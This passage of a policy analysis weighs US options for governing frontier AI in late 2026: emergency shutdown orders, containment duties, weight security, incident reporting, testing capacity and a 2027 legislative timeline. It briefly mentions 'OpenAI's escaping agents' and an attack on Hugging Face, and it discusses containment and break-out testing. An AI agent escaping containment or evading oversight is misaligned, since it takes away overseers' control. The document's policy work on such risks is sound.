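Halting a model also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June. A provisional order could last more than twice as long, and by the time one is issued, hospitals, banks and software companies may have built much more of their work around a single model. A sudden stop could also cause an accident, for example if an agent was halfway through transferring patients' records.

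Orders can be less severe than a complete shutdown. The kill switch bill would require CISA to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Section 8 allows partial orders but does not require the Secretary to consider what users would lose. That requirement would be easy to add.

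Users also need to prepare for a model being halted. A hospital that relies on a model for urgent work should have a second supplier or a manual procedure, and should practise switching to it. This would help during ordinary breakdowns as well as when the government orders a halt. Regulators of hospitals, banks and utilities could require such a fallback under their existing rules for other essential suppliers, or Congress could give them the power to require it.

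### Copies beyond reach

A shutdown order will not stop a criminal who has stolen a model or downloaded its weights. Section 8 applies by default to modified versions of a halted model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A cloud company renting chips to a thief would probably not be bound.

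Congress could also let officials order data centres in the United States to stop running a named model. This would be more practical than searching private computers, because large models need many chips. Cloud companies would need a reliable way to recognise the model without reading all their customers' data, and someone who stole the model could still run it in a country that ignores the order.

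The power to halt a model is most useful while the developer has the only copies, as when a new model is in internal tests or customers can reach it only through the company's servers. An emergency order could also stop a developer from publishing the weights of an exceptionally dangerous model, but it would have to come before anyone downloaded them. After that, only the defences in hospitals, power companies and DNA suppliers would still help.

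## Which priorities government can act on soonest

Congress could create a duty to report AI incidents within months, but a data centre that can resist the most capable states takes years to build. Legislators therefore have to consider how soon each measure could work as well as how much it matters. Tractability is how readily a government can make real progress on a problem with the powers, knowledge, staff and support it has or could soon get. Six questions help to estimate it:

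- Do the technical means exist? Developers know how to cut a test environment off from the internet, so a law can require it. Nobody knows how to build a useful model that resists every jailbreak.
- Can an outsider check compliance? An inspector can test whether an agent can reach the internet, but will struggle to find an incident that a company has left out of its reports.
- Does an agency have the authority and the staff? Legal authority is of little use to an office with no one to exercise it.
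- How long until the measure takes effect? The clock runs until something changes inside a company, which can be years after a president signs the law.
- What does it cost the government and the companies?
- Is there enough political support? Many legislators who support an aim will vote against a particular bill.

### Seven measures compared

| Measure | Technical means | Outside checks | Authority and staff | Time to take effect | Public cost | Political support | Tractability |
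|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Available | Partial, since companies can hide incidents | State laws only, but few staff needed | Months | Low | Broad | High |
| Emergency plans | Available | Drills | Mostly existing powers | Months | Low for plans, high for upgrades | Little opposition | High |
| Robustness research and test standards | Good tests, no full solution | Repeated tests | Existing powers, small staff | Months for contests, a year or more for standards | Low | Little opposition | High |
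| Containment duties | Mostly available | Inspectors can try to break out | No federal power or inspectors | One to two years | Low, as developers pay most | Growing | Medium |
| Emergency powers | Available for models on company servers | Shutdown drills | Borrowed powers, few experts | At once on paper, about a year in practice | Low | Divided | Medium |
| Testing and audits | Partial | A clean result proves little | Voluntary, far too few staff | One to two years | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Broad for tests, divided on blocking releases | Medium |
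| Weight-security standards | Available for SL3, not for SL5 | Attack exercises | No general federal power, few cleared testers | One to two years for SL3, 2028 or later for SL5 | Low for SL3 rules, up to tens of billions for SL5 sites | Broad for the aim | Medium for SL3, low for SL5 |

These ratings are judgements about the United States in early December 2026. Someone who cares more about cost than speed could reasonably change several of them.

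Incident reporting rates high because developers already investigate serious incidents and Congress can adapt three states' rules. The Institute for Security and Technology found broader agreement on this duty than on any other in the federal proposals it considered. The rating depends on Congress defining a reportable incident in the statute. If Congress leaves the definition to regulators, the duty could stall for years, as the reporting duty in the 2022 cyber law has.

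Agencies can draw up emergency plans, collect contacts and hold drills under powers they already have. CSET suggests the Department of Homeland Security as the lead because it already works with the agencies responsible for each part of critical infrastructure, though all of them need more AI expertise. The rating covers only the plans, which are cheap, and excludes the larger expense of replacing old equipment that a drill exposes at a water utility.

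To improve robustness, agencies can already fund research, run contests and require minimum test scores in their own contracts. The high rating applies to finding and comparing weaknesses. No one knows how long it will take to develop a reliable fix for prompt injection.

Containment uses mostly ordinary network security, and inspectors can test it without seeing a model's weights. The obstacle is that no federal agency has general authority to inspect a developer's test environments. The estimate of one to two years includes about six months to write the rules and up to a year for companies to comply.

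An emergency power could become law in one vote, but officials would still need methods for assessing the danger and staff who can use them. Critics fear a president would abuse the power. The June order against Anthropic suggests that officials will act quickly with or without a suitable law, so the power is more urgent than its rating implies.

The biggest obstacle to testing and audits is a shortage of staff. CAISI has $10 million a year. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank IFP, recommends at least $84 million and 184 staff. It also notes that the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million. A bigger budget would not fill the posts immediately. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, experts' pay and classified computing facilities are harder to arrange than the computing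 power for the tests.

How soon government can act on weight security depends on which attackers it wants to stop. A rule set at RAND's SL3, which is aimed at insiders and organised criminals, would require measures that companies can already buy or build. SL5 would take longer, since the draft standard is meant to let developers reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

Political support is the hardest factor to assess. After the November elections, Adam Thierer predicted in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a Democratic Congress would concentrate on investigations and subpoenas and probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that any bill must also survive a presidential veto. Both writers favour light regulation, so their forecasts match what they want.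 But deadlock is a real risk, which favours measures that agencies can begin without a new law.

### How experts have ranked the priorities

The most systematic ranking is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study led by RAND and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' security. Researchers first interviewed five senior experts. They then held a workshop where 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each of the 68 projects would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts on each.

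The researchers combined these figures in one formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort here includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. The last term divides the credit equally among everyone working on a problem, including the new project. If three groups are already at work, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit.

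| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with developers | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing companies | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.5 | 0.59 |
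| Technical security standards | 32.5 | 0.54 |
| Specifications for elite attack exercises | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Recommendations for incident response | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| Public hub of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy scored highest on importance. Under it, the United States would tell other states in advance how it would respond to theft or sabotage, for example with sanctions. The hub, a free collection of guidance and training material, scored highest on cost-effectiveness but lowest on importance among the 20 projects with published scores. Audit protocols scored well on both measures.

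The exact order deserves little weight. Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had seen. This gives a single top rating enormous influence:

- Ten experts all give a 4: the average is 10.
- Nine experts give a 3 and one gives a 5: (9 × 1 + 100) ÷ 10 = 10.9.

The second project ranks higher even though nine of the ten experts thought it less important. With only 14 raters, one enthusiastic rater could move a project several places. Irregular could also profit from the results, because it sells audits and attack exercises, which ranked second and third on cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

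Cost-effectiveness is also different from tractability. Confidential computing scores poorly partly because it is difficult and other people may already be working on it, but that is no reason for a government to avoid it. Audit protocols score well because a small team can write them, but running compulsory audits takes licensed assessors, a budget and a law, so testing and audits rate only medium in the comparison of seven measures.

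CSET's analysts looked for cheap measures with few drawbacks, many of them possible under existing powers, but did not score them. They found such measures in three areas: sharing the government's security expertise, making developers more open, and agreeing on good practice. For example, agencies that run secure sites can share security lessons with developers without revealing secret intelligence. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET also proposes a secure line for whistleblowers to reach a government body such as CAISI.

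Fist and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI may soon automate AI research. They are unsure whether government should ever slow that research, so they looked for steps that would be worthwhile either way. Each of their 23 recommendations had to meet five conditions:

1. It restricts only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. It does little to slow the spread of existing AI, and preferably speeds it up.
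3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
4. It does not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage.
5. It avoids creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

The recommendations cover transparency, government capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. Some fit the conditions well, such as spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would look for new pathogens in wastewater and among travellers, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic. Others, such as much tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, are "low-regret" only for people who share the writers' view of China. The fifth condition counts against a licensing system from the start, so the fact that the list doesn't include one is weak evidence against licensing.

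All three groups want government and developers to share more information about threats and outsiders to assess the developers' work. CSET and IFP both give CAISI the central role, as did CNAS (2025), a national security think tank. Their agreement is only partly independent, because the groups draw on much of the same work. A senior author of the workshop paper also co-wrote RAND's framework for securing weights and wrote the plan for SL5 that IFP published and now recommends.

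### Rival views of what should come first

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI recommends first strengthening CAISI by giving it a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. CAISI would take on new duties only as its capacity grew. Eventually the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. With the federal system in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

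The Institute for Security and Technology assessed what each clause of the blueprint would take to implement. It considers public safety frameworks and transparency reports the most ready, because companies already publish them and California and the EU have suitable templates. Whistleblower protection is also easy to legislate, and agencies can already refuse to buy untested models, although they would need a recognised test to apply. The pre-release evaluations and audits depend on methods and assessors that do not yet exist.

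Congress would create a danger if it cancelled state laws before the federal replacement was ready, because it can cancel them in a day while the replacement takes years to build. The institute also criticises releasing models automatically when an evaluation deadline is missed. If CAISI could evaluate eight models a year and developers submitted twenty, twelve would be released without a completed evaluation. The rule would be least effective when officials had the most models to evaluate. A short extension would be safer, though it would give an understaffed agency the power to delay every developer.

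Supporters of binding rules think OpenAI's plan leaves companies with too much control. The twenty groups behind the September letter published by ARI range from Consumer Reports to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They want binding standards, and they want states to remain free to go further. Whistleblower protection is among the easiest measures to pass, but they mention it only as one of several further measures that deserve attention. They see binding standards as the minimum for a law, even if Congress could pass one without them quickly.

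ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* alleges that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI sets minimum conditions for any federal law, including evaluation before release and a defined procedure for restricting dangerous models. Because no market of independent assessors exists yet, government would evaluate models at first and gradually hand the work over to approved private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks government assessment could be quicker, since there are only about five frontier developers. This would avoid the conflict of interest of a company paying its own assessor, but government would still have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

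The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, would first ask whether existing law already covers a problem. It argues that nobody in 1996 could have predicted the internet's future and that detailed AI rules written in 2026 could prevent benefits nobody has thought of. It accepts that cybersecurity and the government's own use of AI may need specific rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on Senator Cantwell's principles, Londono (2026) adds that a federal framework would help only if it replaced the state laws. In the Washington Examiner, Londono writes that a light touch does not mean doing nothing, and warns against answering every advance "with panic and heavier regulation".

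This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute. It applies much less to drills, incident reports or DNA screening, which remain useful however AI develops. A narrow statute with clear limits might also have restricted Anthropic less in June than improvised export controls did.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar consider all of this inadequate. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders has since called for "immediate and bold action". If superintelligence could escape all human control,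 a report filed within 72 hours would not fix the problem, and the difficulty of a ban would not justify choosing an easier measure that fails.

Opponents see the bill as a threat to liberty, and R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes it as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. A pause is more tractable than its critics suggest in one respect, because frontier training needs large data centres that are hard to hide from the host country's government. But it is hard to define, has little political support and, above all, would be hard to enforce in other countries. Fist and colleagues report that no technology for verifying an international agreement on AI is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it.

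A government that might one day want a pause would need many of the things that opponents of a pause also support, such as capable testers, reliable incident reports and tested shutdown procedures. Verification research would also be useful for an agreement much narrower than a pause. Supporters and opponents can therefore agree on part of a first-year programme, though supporters would object strongly if frontier training continued in the meantime.

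### Whether to start with the easy measures

Critics of starting with the easiest measures say these are rarely the most important, and the workshop scores seem to support this. Before the researchers merged similar projects, only audit protocols ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The guidance hub was the most extreme example of an easy project of little importance.

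But the published scores exaggerate the conflict. Gekker and colleagues give figures only for projects that ranked near the top on at least one of the two measures, leaving out 48 of the 68. Similarly, if a school admitted pupils for excellence in either music or mathematics, its best musicians would tend to look weak at mathematics, even if the two talents were unrelated in the population. Incident reporting and security standards also scored 32.5 on importance, not far below the 35.2 of the tenth most important project. Some easy measures are clearly worth doing, but others are mainly useful to legislators as publicity.

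How Congress drafts an easy measure can matter more than which one it chooses. For instance, the definition of loss of control determines whether officials would have heard about OpenAI's escaping agents before or after the attack on Hugging Face.

Supporters of starting with simple measures reply that these build the capacity for harder ones. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for advanced AI, recommends early reporting rules partly so that officials learn to collect, analyse and share sensitive information securely. CSET similarly argues that by working out good practice with companies, officials would discover which future rules are realistic. They might find, for example, that a fixed limit on acceptable risk is workable but a required level of resistance to jailbreaks is not.

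State legislation offers some support for this. Illinois legislators started from the text of California's disclosure law and added mandatory audits, so the weaker law did not prevent a stronger one.

Federal experience is less encouraging. After two years of voluntary testing, CAISI is still short of money and staff and no longer publishes its findings. Capacity disappears when budgets shrink or experts leave. An easy first law can also let legislators claim they have dealt with the problem.

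Congress can reduce both risks by writing the next step into the first law. CNAS recommended in 2025 that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. A reporting law could require such a plan by a fixed date and guarantee several years of funding for the people who would carry it out. Without those provisions, there is little to support the argument that easy measures build capacity.

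### A one-year sequence for Congress

Suppose the new Congress wants to do as much as it can in 2027. It should begin with whatever takes longest, even if those items are not the first it finishes. Independent verifiers are among the slowest. Even if the July version of the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 February 2027, their first report might not arrive until January 2029, and a major bill is very unlikely to pass in the first month of a new Congress. A law enacted in December would move every deadline back by ten months:

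| Step | Date if enacted on 1 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Licensing rules due (180 days) | 29 May 2028 |
| Last day for the largest developers to hire a verifier (one more year) | 29 May 2029 |
| First report due (six more months) | November 2029 |

It therefore makes sense to let government testers begin the work and to bring in private verifiers later.

The testers take time as well. CAISI's present budget would cover about 40 people. If it could recruit and clear 12 more each month, it would need a year to reach the 184 that IFP recommends:

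(184 − 40) ÷ 12 = 12 months

If Congress put the money in the ordinary federal budget for the year starting 1 October 2027, hiring could not begin until that date. A separate appropriation in March would let hiring begin in April, and about 108 of the 144 recruits could be at work by the end of December.

| Period in 2027 | What Congress and agencies start | What should be ready by the end of the period |
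|---|---|---|
| January to March | Money for testers, clearances, robustness research and the design of a small secure site; a short bill on incident reports and whistleblowers | Emergency contacts at every frontier developer; antitrust guidance on sharing threats |
| April to June | Hiring; a public contest to attack models; hearings on the main bill | The short bill in law; a first emergency drill |
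| July to September | The main law on containment, SL3, testing and emergency orders | Reporting duty in force; contest results published |
| October to December | Technical rules for the main law; construction of the secure site | A drill in which developers shut down a model; a first summary of incidents |

The small secure site comes early because architects, guards and cleared staff take time to find. Funding for robustness research also comes early because nobody can say when the research will produce a solution. Government can start both before there is agreement on how to regulate companies.

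The short bill would define incidents by events staff can observe and protect any employee who reports one. Passing it separately has a drawback, because those popular clauses might otherwise help the harder ones pass Congress. To keep up the pressure, the short bill should require the Commerce Department to submit draft rules on containment and testing by the end of June.

The main law should take effect in stages. The emergency power could apply at once. Containment rules would follow about six months later, once the department had written them, and SL3 would be required a year after that. Compulsory testing would begin in April 2028, when CAISI should have its full staff. If hiring fell behind, CAISI could examine the most capable models first and take longer over the rest. State laws would stay in force at least until the matching federal duties began.

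If the president vetoes the main bill or the Senate never votes on it, sponsors could try to attach its least disputed parts to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Agencies would still have the testers, contacts and drills, and state legislatures could adopt the definitions and containment rules that Congress drafted.
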